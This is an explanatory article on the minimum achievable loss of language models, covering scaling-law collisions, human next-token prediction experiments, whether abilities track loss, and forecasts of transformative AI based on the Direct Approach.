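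Cagnetta and colleagues explain why more text lowers the loss so slowly. A model can use a word from far back in the context only if it has seen enough text to distinguish a weak long-range correlation from chance. The random error in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the amount of text. If, for illustration, correlations halve whenever the distance doubles, a model needs four times as much text to use a context twice as long. On Wikipedia articles, doubling the context removes only about 17% of the loss that remains above the limit, so at this assumed decay rate, halving that loss would take nearly 200 times as much text. With measured rates, the theory closely predicted the learning curves of small models on two collections of text.

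Developers already train models on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, and MAI-Base-2's developers planned to repeat text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes eventually disappears.

Filtering out noise, such as garbled pages and spam, reduces the supply of text further. Noise raises the minimum loss and uses up computation, and a model learns little from it. Microsoft AI (2026) states that it trained an earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, only on clean data and did not use other companies' models to teach it. According to zrss's notes on the technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, the training text was 30 trillion tokens from public and licensed human sources, with none written by language models. Developers can add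 AI-written text to increase the supply, but this changes the distribution the model learns to predict, and therefore the minimum loss.

The computation available for each token also limits how low the loss can go. MAI-Base-2 performs about 160 billion operations to predict each token, whether the next word is "the" or the result of a long calculation. Its loss would therefore level off at the bounded minimum for a network of that design, however much text it trained on.

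### The collision that Kaplan and colleagues predicted

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their scaling trends contradicted each other. When computation (C) was used as efficiently as possible, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.050, while the number of training tokens (D) grew only as C^0.26. When text was the limit, the loss fell as D^−0.095. Substituting the token growth into this second trend gives a loss that falls only as C^−0.025. At some point the first trend would therefore predict a lower loss than is achievable with that much text.

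"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its trends would meet at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop-days (9 × 10^23 operations), with a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The paper says these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The obvious conclusion is that at least one trend must break down by then. The paper also conjectures that a transformer at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

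In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models of small images. They did not know how to resolve it, but suggested that larger networks learn more from each example until they reach the limit set by the data. The computation trend would then bend to follow the data trend.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the problem to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same number of tokens and the same learning rate schedule for every model. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment, and a model looks worse when measured partway through a schedule designed for a longer run. This made extra text seem less valuable than extra parameters. With a suitable schedule for each run, the best number of tokens grew roughly as C^0.5. The data-limited loss then falls as C^−0.0475, almost parallel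 to the computation trend, so the two would meet only at an amount of computation far out of reach.

Training has since passed the predicted meeting point. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 44 times as much computation as predicted for that point, and MAI-Base-2 has nearly three times as many parameters and used 50 times as many tokens. Microsoft's fitted curve is still falling at that scale, so the conjecture was wrong about where improvement would end. Its estimate of 1.7 for the minimum loss is close to the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated, but probably by luck, because the calculation relied on a trend that turned out to be wrong and the two groups used different text.

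### People on the same task

People are much further from the minimum than any large model. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models in two experiments.

In the first, 60 people read random web pages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on pages from the same collection, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

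Measuring the loss requires probabilities, as in Cover and King's betting game, but nobody can write one down for each of 50,000 possible next tokens. In the second experiment, 54 people therefore compared just two tokens at a time, the real next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They chose one of 11 confidence levels, from 1% to 99%.

Such comparisons are enough to calculate a probability. In the kettle example, someone who thinks coffee is 0.29 times as likely as tea, and soup 0.14 times as likely, must give tea a probability of 1/(1 + 0.29 + 0.14), or 70%. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of alternatives, weighting each one to correct for how often GPT-2 suggests it. By this measure, people again did worse than the small GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

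The second result is less certain than the first. It covers only 120 contexts and assumes that all participants share the same probabilities. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and a person who predicts well but expresses confidence badly gets a high loss. However, using a small sample of alternatives tends to make the estimated loss too low, which favours the participants.

Unfamiliar tokens handicapped the human participants in both experiments. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words, the gap in correct guesses between people and models narrowed considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that they could still be poor at planning. This limits what we can conclude about intelligence from the comparison, but knowing more is a legitimate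 way to predict better.

The study also casts doubt on older figures for "human-level" loss. A widely cited 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same loss, so these values correspond to about 2.5 and 3.0 nats per word. By these figures, GPT-3 was still much worse than people at predicting text.

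But the 12 was extrapolated, not measured. In a 2017 study, researchers asked people to rate how human various sentences looked, related the ratings to the perplexity of the weak models of the time, and extended the curve far beyond the data to the rating of real human sentences. The result estimates how low a model's loss would have to be before its sentences looked human, not how well people predict. Another figure, a human perplexity of 1 to 2 on a test called LAMBADA, had no stated source, and the test's passages were chosen so that the last word can be guessed from the broader context.

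Some forecasters had extended GPT-3's loss curve to a supposed human level to predict when human-level AI would arrive. If Shlegeris and colleagues are right, GPT-2 had already passed people at next-token prediction in 2019, when people still wrote far more coherent text than it did.

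## Do abilities grow in step as the loss falls?

A model's abilities generally improve as its loss falls, but not at any fixed rate. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens take little skill to predict. A skill that people value may affect so few tokens that the average hardly changes when a model acquires it. Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities.

### The last bits

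In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that "the last bits are deepest". A model learns common, easy patterns first, so the loss that remains late in training comes from the hard ones. A model that knows nothing has a loss of 8 bits per character. The loss falls to about 5 bits once the model learns how often each letter occurs, to 3 or 4 once it learns vocabulary and punctuation, and to a little under 3 once it learns which words tend to occur together. The model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and by then each further reduction of 0.1 bits takes more training than the last.

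Gwern's example of a later stage is a sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so a model that always gets the pronoun right has a loss only about 0.014 bits per character lower (Gwern says less than 0.02), even though any reader would notice a wrong pronoun at once. If a story describes a character as alive and ten sentences later as dead, Gwern estimates that the mistake adds even less, under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

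The same arithmetic applies to reasoning. Suppose that text requires a certain reasoning step once in 10,000 tokens, and that learning the step raises the probability a model gives the right token from 12% to 89%. This lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats and the average loss by 0.0002 nats per token. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would get the same reduction from about 1% more computation, so nobody could tell from the loss curve whether it had learned the step. Such a model is 0.13 nats above the minimum, which equals the combined reduction from about 650 skills of this size.

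Besides such skills, the gap includes obscure birthdays, authors' favourite phrases and the factors of large numbers. Gwern's reasons for doubt include the possibilities that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason, or that learning to reason might take more text than exists.

Even a small GPT-2 predicted text better than the people Shlegeris and colleagues tested, but it could not have replaced them as writers. This counts against Gwern's view that a model could replace people in any kind of writing job once it reached the human level of prediction, which Gwern took to be about 0.7 bits per character.

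### A thin last slice

nostalgebraist agrees that the loss will keep falling, that it might fall all the way to the entropy of text, and that a model at that point would have a large share of all human abilities. The objection is that none of this tells us how fast the abilities arrive. If ten times as much computation makes a model noticeably more intelligent, scaling laws matter for near-term forecasts. If it takes 10^100 times as much, they don't. In the worst case, most of the abilities that make up general intelligence would lie in a last tiny fraction of a bit above the entropy. Researchers would need far larger test sets just to distinguish such a difference from sampling noise.

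A model can come close to the minimum loss without learning the skill a task requires. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a predictor that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions. When the players choose at random among the open columns, the first column fills up only in about the last 4% of the game, so this predictor's loss is only about 0.02 nats per move above the minimum. Keeping track of the board is the only skill the game involves, but it lowers the loss by only those 0.02 nats, and would lower it by even less in a taller grid.

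According to nostalgebraist, people who expected fast progress relied on evidence that GPT-3 was more intelligent than GPT-2. The loss fell by only about a quarter between the two models, from about 2.3 nats per token to 1.73. Gwern calculated that it had roughly halved and asked what another 30% would bring, but that calculation compared GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3) with GPT-3's in nats. Any gain in ability therefore came with a smaller fall in loss than Gwern thought.

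In mid-2021 nostalgebraist expected larger models to be very useful but not intelligent in any way that GPT-2 was not, a view they no longer fully endorsed when the essay appeared that November. Models have since gone far beyond this prediction, and one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yet on OpenAI's test text, the loss fell by only about a fifth between GPT-3.5 and the newest models. Reward training also contributed to their abilities, so the lower loss can't explain the whole gain. But the extreme version of the thin-slice scenario is wrong, because models acquired many of the abilities people care about while their loss was still well above the minimum. Other important abilities could still lie in the last slice.

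### Images near the minimum

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained image generators further to classify images, and found that classification kept improving smoothly even as the generative loss approached its floor. The paper also reports that, for images of 8 by 8 pixels, generators with almost a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the estimated minimum loss.

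This is less surprising given how little information a label contains. Naming one of 1,000 equally common classes takes ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Knowing an image's class can therefore lower the loss by at most 6.9 nats for the entire image, while most of the loss comes from the exact shades of the pixels. A model could be within a few nats of the minimum and still have much to learn about what the images show. The result supports Gwern's argument, although it concerns one narrow ability and the minimum was a fitted constant.

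### A guarantee for simple tasks

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, prove that a model close enough to the minimum must do well on certain classification tasks. One example is deciding whether a film review is favourable. We can add the words "This movie is" to the review and compare the model's probabilities for next words such as "good" and "boring". Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it well. For these tasks,

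classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

where ε is the model's distance above the minimum in nats, τ is the classification loss with the true probabilities, B is the largest weight allowed in the sum, and γ measures how much of the training text resembles the text of the task.

The proof combines two facts. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence is small, the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, so any weighted sum of them is also nearly right. In the worst case, all of the model's errors fall on the kind of text that the task uses. If that text makes up a thousandth of the training distribution, the gap between the model's loss and the minimum on that text can be 1,000 times the average gap.

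Because of this worst case, the theorem guarantees very little for real models. With B = 1, γ = 0.001 and the Llama-sized model's distance of 0.13 nats, the square root comes to 16. That makes the bound useless, because a classifier that never leans towards either answer scores 1 on a common measure of classification loss. For the square root to fall to 0.1, the model would have to be within 0.000005 nats of the minimum.

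Actual models do much better than the bound. Saunshi and colleagues correctly classified 82.6% of sentences from film reviews using a small GPT-2's probabilities for at most 30 words, and 85.4% when they added a suitable prompt. Training the whole network on the task gave 91.4% without the prompt. The model's errors are probably spread more evenly than in the worst case. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model far above the minimum will be bad at a particular task.

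### Equal losses, different abilities

Scores on other tasks usually rise as the loss falls, which is why developers use the loss to compare models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) investigated where this relation fails. The researchers generated artificial text from sources with known probabilities so they could calculate the minimum loss, which was 3.196 for a random grammar, 3.758 for a source with hidden states, and 1.865 for text written by Meta's language model OPT. Their networks filled in a missing word from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token, but the minimum has the same meaning.

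Liu and colleagues tested what the networks had learned by training a simple classifier on the networks' internal representations. For the grammar text, for example, the classifier had to identify a hidden grammatical category. Among networks with practically the same loss, the classifier was more accurate with larger ones, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden-state text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Accuracy also kept rising as the networks continued training after their loss had levelled off.

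They then compared a normally trained network with two predictors designed to separate loss from usefulness. One was a network of the same size with an extra training objective that made it worse at the later tasks without raising its loss. The other was a lookup table of the true probabilities.

| Predictor of the grammar text | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained network | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
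| Network trained to do badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst results on both tasks.

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of normal training to noise that persists at the minimum. The loss there is above zero, so each new batch of text still pushes the network's weights in random directions. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this noise gradually moves the network towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In their experiments, networks in flatter regions also did better on the later tasks.

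All three predictors give nearly the same probabilities, so text sampled from them would look almost the same. They differ in how easily a simple classifier can use the information inside them. For language models, this means the loss doesn't fully determine how good a starting point a base model is for reward training. A forecast based only on the minimum loss leaves out this difference between base models.

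A model's predictions on new text can even get worse as its training loss falls, if it is memorising text that it sees repeatedly. Badger and Neligeorge trained a network with about 75 million parameters on many passes through about 50 million tokens. The network predicted new text better when they trained it to match an estimate of each token's entropy instead of minimising the loss.

They also offer a proof that if the training loss falls below the entropy, the loss on new text must rise by at least as much. This claim is too strong, because it ignores that the model has already seen the training text. For example, if a million training documents have an entropy of 1,000 nats each, a predictor can give half of its probability to exact copies of them and the other half to the true distribution. Its loss is then about 14.5 nats on a memorised document, and on a new one it is at most 0.7 nats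 higher than the true distribution's. Memorising can therefore greatly lower the training loss while barely changing how well a model predicts other text.

### Routes without a map

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well has learned what produces its data. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the models were given only the routes. Some models were trained on the shortest routes, some on shortest routes with random variation in the length of each street, and some on random walks.

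The models did very well on ordinary measures. Their top-ranked turn was almost always legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with the legal turn ranked least likely. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route model completed only 66% of its routes validly, and with 10% replaced, it completed 6%.

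Even the random-walk model seemed to lack a coherent map. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination allow the same continuations, but the model treated them as equivalent only about half of the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the model's routes, the map contained streets running in impossible directions. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the real street map.

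In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the same kinds of models and reached a different conclusion about the random walks. They could read the taxi's current position from the random-walk model's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they changed its stored position to another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position. It chose that turn in only 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead, and never when they left the stored position unchanged.

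| Training routes | Intersections whose position is reliably readable | Valid routes with 10% forced detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 6% |
| Shortest, with variation | 17.1% | 4% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 100% |

Most of the random-walk model's errors occurred because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long rides, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true position becomes so weak that the model can confuse it with another. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, while test rides began 32 moves away. Beckmann and colleagues reduced the share of test rides on which the model left the real streets from 8.5% to 2.7% by strengthening the pattern for the correct position after each move.

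The original conclusion still holds for the models trained on shortest routes. Those routes never include recovering from a wrong turn, so what a model predicts after a wrong turn has no effect on its training loss. Random walks include wrong turns of every kind, so those predictions do affect the loss. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern with the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games handled forced moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately. A low loss on a narrow set of texts is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding than a low loss on a varied one.

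The abilities behind navigation also developed at different times. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller random-walk model during training and found that it learned which turns were legal, and the rough direction of the destination, before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. At first it grouped intersections that allow the same turns, which is enough to lower the loss without a precise map. This fits Gwern's view that models learn easy patterns first.

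The shape of the network matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 narrow layers for the taxi task. The smaller of Vafa and colleagues' two designs had about as many parameters, but in 12 wider layers. Adding layers helped substantially, but widening them hardly helped. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, a narrow random-walk model stayed on the streets in 96.7% of rides, compared with 91.5% for the much larger original, although both contained an accurate map.

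In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues reported a similar failure in physics. A model that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately did not apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to related tasks. The model may still have learned those laws, since the taxi results suggest that a model can contain the right structure and fail to use it in an unfamiliar situation. Either way, the failure matters to someone who wants to use the model for new physics.

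At the exact minimum, this problem disappears for every situation that can occur in the data. Vafa and colleagues prove that if, after every legal sequence, a model gives positive probability to all legal next moves and no others, then it can generate exactly the sequences that the map allows. A perfect predictor of random walks meets this condition, but the game with seven columns shows that a nearly perfect predictor might not be close to meeting it.

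### Learnable structure and noise

Epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a limited observer can extract from data, helps explain why a model's abilities don't always track its loss. Finzi and colleagues argue that the loss reflects only what remains unpredictable after training. Two models trained on different texts can reach the same loss even though one had to learn much more, and what it learned may be useful elsewhere.

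Their estimate from the area under the loss curve takes a simple form if the loss follows the Chinchilla formula and computation is plentiful:

structure learned ≈ β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

where D is the number of tokens and B and β are the constants of the data term. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, 15.6 trillion tokens contain about 5 × 10^11 nats of learnable structure, or roughly 90 gigabytes. Halving the distance to the minimum takes 11.9 times as many tokens, and the learnable structure then grows by a factor of six. The loss itself falls by less than 4%, from 1.82 to 1.75. The estimate of 90 gigabytes may be several times too high, because the area method usually gives larger values than a more rigorous one, but an error by a constant factor would not affect the factor of six.

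This is a quantitative version of the last-bits argument, and it has the same weakness, because the additional structure could be methods of reasoning or a very large number of facts. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

Their comparisons between datasets suggest that epiplexity is related to useful learning. Web text had the most learnable structure of the three datasets, followed by chess games and then small images, where over 99% of the information was random detail. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images. They also found that a method for automatically adjusting the mixture of training text selected text with higher epiplexity, and the resulting model did better on benchmarks and on other collections of text.

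More computation doesn't always lead a model to learn more structure. In a further experiment with the cellular automaton rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted a later row directly with networks that first worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct method was better, and the networks had to learn many patterns of moving and colliding structures. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step method suddenly became better, probably because the networks had learned the automaton's simple rule and could apply it repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, even though the predictions had improved. Finzi and colleagues consider this uncommon and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data.

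### What a very small gap guarantees

For a model very near the minimum, we can calculate which abilities the low loss guarantees. In any kind of context, a model's average loss is at least as high as the perfect predictor's, so a good result in one kind of context can't offset a bad one in another. If a skill would lower the loss by 2 nats each time a text requires it, a model that completely lacks the skill must be above the minimum by at least 2 nats multiplied by how often the skill is needed. A model closer to the minimum than that must have at least part of the skill.

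| Distance above the minimum, in nats per token | The model must have at least part of any 2-nat skill needed more often than |
|---|---|
| 0.13 (the Llama-sized model) | once in 15 tokens |
| 0.016 (three halvings later) | once in 125 tokens |
| 0.001 | once in 2,000 tokens |
| 0.0002 | once in 10,000 tokens |

Reaching the last row would take about 2 × 10^18 times the Llama-sized model's computation, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. No model that people could build this way will have a loss low enough to guarantee that it has learned the rare reasoning step from the beginning of this section. But models already have many skills that their loss doesn't guarantee, because what they learn from common cases often carries over to rare ones. Testing a model directly is a much easier way to find out whether it has a particular skill. On problems that all require the reasoning step,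 a model that has learned it gives the right token a probability of 89%, compared with 12% for a model that hasn't, so a few dozen problems would reveal the difference.

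## What have forecasters concluded from the distance to the minimum?

Forecasters have tried to use the loss to predict when human-level or economically transformative AI will arrive. Their central estimates run from the mid-2020s to the 2060s. Much of the spread comes from guesses about things other than the loss, such as how well people can spot machine-written text and how fast spending on AI will grow.

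### Benchmark scores against the loss

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used loss to predict how larger models would score on tests, so it did not need to decide which loss counts as human level. OpenAI had published the scores of eight models of increasing size, up to GPT-3, on 11 categories of test, including translation, arithmetic and working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden plotted these scores against each model's loss, extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to estimate how much computation each loss would take. Near-perfect scores seemed to need at least 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought that 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, and that better algorithms might cut the requirement tenfold.

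The method assumes that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, which is only roughly true, but it has worked fairly well. When Finnveden added GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had reported its scores on only four of his tests, and their average was on the trend. GPT-4 did better than the curves predicted on school science questions and worse on pronouns and on reading questions that involve arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested similar curves by predicting the scores of the models with the lowest loss from the scores of the other models. Average scores over many tasks were fairly predictable.

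Models have since reached near-perfect scores on some popular tests. Epoch AI's *GPT capabilities progress* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, although o3 also had reward training, which Finnveden's curves leave out. Finnveden also guessed, correctly so far, that a model with near-perfect scores would still be much worse than people at many important tasks and would probably not automate most of the economy.

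### A date from Shannon's estimate

In October 2021, Matthew Barnett looked for a loss that would by itself indicate human-level language ability. He chose 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lower figure for the entropy of English. He took the record losses on eight benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website where researchers submit their results, then drew a straight line through each benchmark's records and noted when it would cross 0.6.

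The dates ranged from November 2021 to November 2034, with a median of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024. A second fitting method, which counted the current record once every two weeks, mostly gave later dates. Barnett concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s, but said this was not his considered view. He had not estimated the entropy of each text collection separately, the website's data was incomplete, some records relied on extra training data, and a straight line might be the wrong curve.

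Taken literally, the forecast did well. By 2024 the best open models had losses of about 0.55 bits per byte on the Pile, and chatbots could write fluently on almost any subject. But the forecast's reasoning doesn't explain this success. A model whose loss equals the entropy is a perfect predictor, far beyond human level, as Barnett pointed out. People also do much worse than 0.6 bits per character when they predict text. And a falling straight line eventually crosses every value, including values below the entropy, which no predictor can reach.

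Barnett wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) that he had changed his mind because no finite amount of computation reduces the loss to its minimum, so human-level performance must come at some loss slightly above it. He and Tamay Besiroglu set out to calculate how far above the minimum that loss is. They called their method the Direct Approach because it uses scaling laws directly instead of comparing computers with brains.

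### How long can a model fool an ideal judge?

The Direct Approach assumes that a model is at least as competent as human experts if no judge can tell its scientific papers from theirs, because any flaw in its ability would give the judge a clue.

Yuxi Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains the calculation as a sequential test, in which the judge reads one token at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. If a person would write the first token with a probability of 2% and the model with 1%, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a person. If the model is three times as likely as a person to write the second token, the odds become 3 to 2 in favour of the model. They move up and down like this until they reach a limit the judge has chosen, such as 100 to 1.

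As in the kettle example, each token of human text moves the logarithm of the odds in the right direction by the reducible loss, on average. For text by the model, the average is nearly the same if the model is close to the minimum. For odds of r to 1, this gives

tokens needed ≈ ln r / reducible loss

A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B has a reducible loss of about 0.13 nats per token by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how probable the text is both under the model and as human writing, would need about 36 tokens of the model's output, or roughly two sentences, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the model wrote it. This estimate applies only to text sampled from a base model with its probabilities unchanged, and a reward-trained assistant may be much easier to recognise.

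For a model to last through a paper of 10,000 tokens, its reducible loss must be at most 4.6/10,000, or about 0.0005 nats per token. Liu simplifies the scaling law for the case where developers choose the best size of model and amount of text for their computation C:

reducible loss = 1070 / C^0.154

Setting this to 0.00046 gives about 3 × 10^41 operations, almost 10^16 times the number for the Llama-sized model. The same formula gives about 1.5 × 10^22 tokens of training text, some 50 million times Epoch's central estimate of the usable public text that people have written.

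### Human judges

No real judge knows the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that a human expert learns more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant factor, which they call the slowdown. With a slowdown of 10, each token changes the logarithm of the expert's odds by a tenth as much as it should. They show that the result is the same on average if the expert updates correctly but notices only a tenth of the evidence. In both cases, the expert needs ten times as many tokens to detect the model.

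The slowdown greatly changes the answer, because under this scaling law a model with ten times as much reducible loss needs only about a three-millionth of the computation. The table applies the formula to a paper of 10,000 tokens and odds of 100 to 1.

| Slowdown | Reducible loss that is low enough | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0005 | 3 × 10^41 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 9 × 10^34 |
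| 53 | 0.024 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 290 | 0.13 | 3 × 10^25 |

If experts were 290 times slower than the ideal judge, then a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would already pass.

These values of 10, 53 and 290 are close to the low, middle and high estimates that Barnett and Besiroglu took from a poll of Epoch's staff. They proposed replacing those estimates with the results of an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers would then compare the volunteers' speed with the ideal judge's. Liu objects that the ideal judge's speed is hard to calculate for human text, since nobody knows the true probability of a phrase that never occurs in the collection. Telling the text of two language models apart would be a better test, because their probabilities are known exactly.

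Liu also makes a rough estimate from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or an AI. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading an estimated 30 to 50 tokens. That corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token, compared with the 0.14 that the formula gives for GPT-4, so the slowdown would be a factor of 5 to 14. But the game used several models, some of unknown size, their makers had already trained them to hold conversations, and players could ask trick questions.

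Barnett suggests another way to guess the slowdown, from how long a known model can write before it stops making sense. An ideal judge would need roughly 9 tokens to be 90% sure that a text came from the 2022 model Chinchilla. If Chinchilla could write coherent tweets but not coherent short blog posts, the slowdown would be between 10 and 50. This convinced him that 10^40 operations was a reasonable hard upper bound for transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35.

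Barnett and Besiroglu's published distribution is wider because they were also unsure how long the model has to last. They put the 15th percentile at about 3,100 tokens and the 85th at about 142,000. With the middle values, a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens, and a judge who stops at 90% confidence, the estimate is about 3 × 10^34 operations. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 3 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^43 operations. The lower tail includes amounts that developers had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust the distribution to account for the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived.

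### From computation to dates

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines this distribution with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. It starts in 2023, with a largest training run that cost $61 million at about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, and gives each operation more weight as algorithms improve. It simulates many possible futures and records the year in which the available computation first exceeds the requirement.

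Since the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, Epoch later moved the whole distribution down. It multiplied the distance from 10^25, measured in powers of ten, by five sevenths, a factor it chose by judgement, so a requirement of 10^35 becomes about 10^32. The page also lists the constant A of the scaling law as 306 instead of Hoffmann and colleagues' 406.4. If the simulation used 306, the requirement would fall by a little more than half, which is negligible in a distribution this wide.

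Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces Epoch's projections of spending and algorithms with the median answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's participants were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, and experts on AI and other risks.

| Inputs for spending and algorithms | Median year for transformative AI | Probability by 2050 |
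|---|---|---|
| Epoch's original values | 2036 | 70% |
| Superforecasters' values | 2065 | 38% |
| Experts' values | 2052 | 49% |
| Epoch's later values, with the requirement adjusted downward | 2029 | 85% |

The first three rows use the same compute requirement, so the minimum loss doesn't explain the 29-year gap between the earliest and latest medians. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch had extrapolated past growth of 34% to 91%. Their estimate of current spending, $35 million, was already too low if Epoch's estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4 is right. The superforecasters also didn't believe the model's conclusion. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while experts gave it 16%.

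Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) varied the slowdown and the required length within ranges that seemed plausible, and some choices moved the median decades later. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of the scaling law made the forecast earlier. The correction has a large effect because the calculation extrapolates the law so far. For an ideal judge and a 10,000-token paper, the correction reduces the required compute from 3 × 10^41 operations to about 10^38.

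Epoch's latest version of the Direct Approach gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and 57% by 2030. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had happened by December 2026, but this is weak evidence against the model, which gave a 90% chance of no transformative AI by 2025. Epoch presents the dates as what current trends imply, not as its staff's overall view. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett gave his own estimate of a 47% chance before 2043. He thought the Direct Approach would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, though he expected the existing alternatives to be worse.

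### Objections to the Direct Approach

An early critic objected that the constant E in a scaling law need not equal the entropy of text. Barnett agreed, but argued that the two would be equal for a flexible enough family of models, and that an estimate from better data could replace the current one.

If E were 0.05 nats above the true entropy, an ideal judge would recognise the model after about 92 tokens, no matter how much computation went into training. A human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 4,900 tokens, which is less than the length of an average paper, so the method would give no upper bound for models of that kind. Estimates of E for the same training runs differ by more than 0.1 nats.

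Forecasters have also confused the units. A commenter on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* asked how the minimum loss could be 1.69 when an earlier estimate of ideal performance was 0.7, but the first figure is in nats per token and the second is in bits per character. In the same units, the newer estimate is lower.

The critic who questioned E also asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people predict tokens so badly. Barnett has a good answer, which is that the Direct Approach estimates how long a judge needs to tell a model's text from text written by people, and never compares the model's loss with a person's.

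Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to general text, mostly from the internet, and scientific papers may have a different minimum loss and different exponents. Barnett accepted this and described the numbers as placeholders until someone measures a scaling law for papers. A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* argued that AI companies have probably already trained on all the papers they can get, and that additional text about other subjects might keep lowering the average loss without making a model any better at science.

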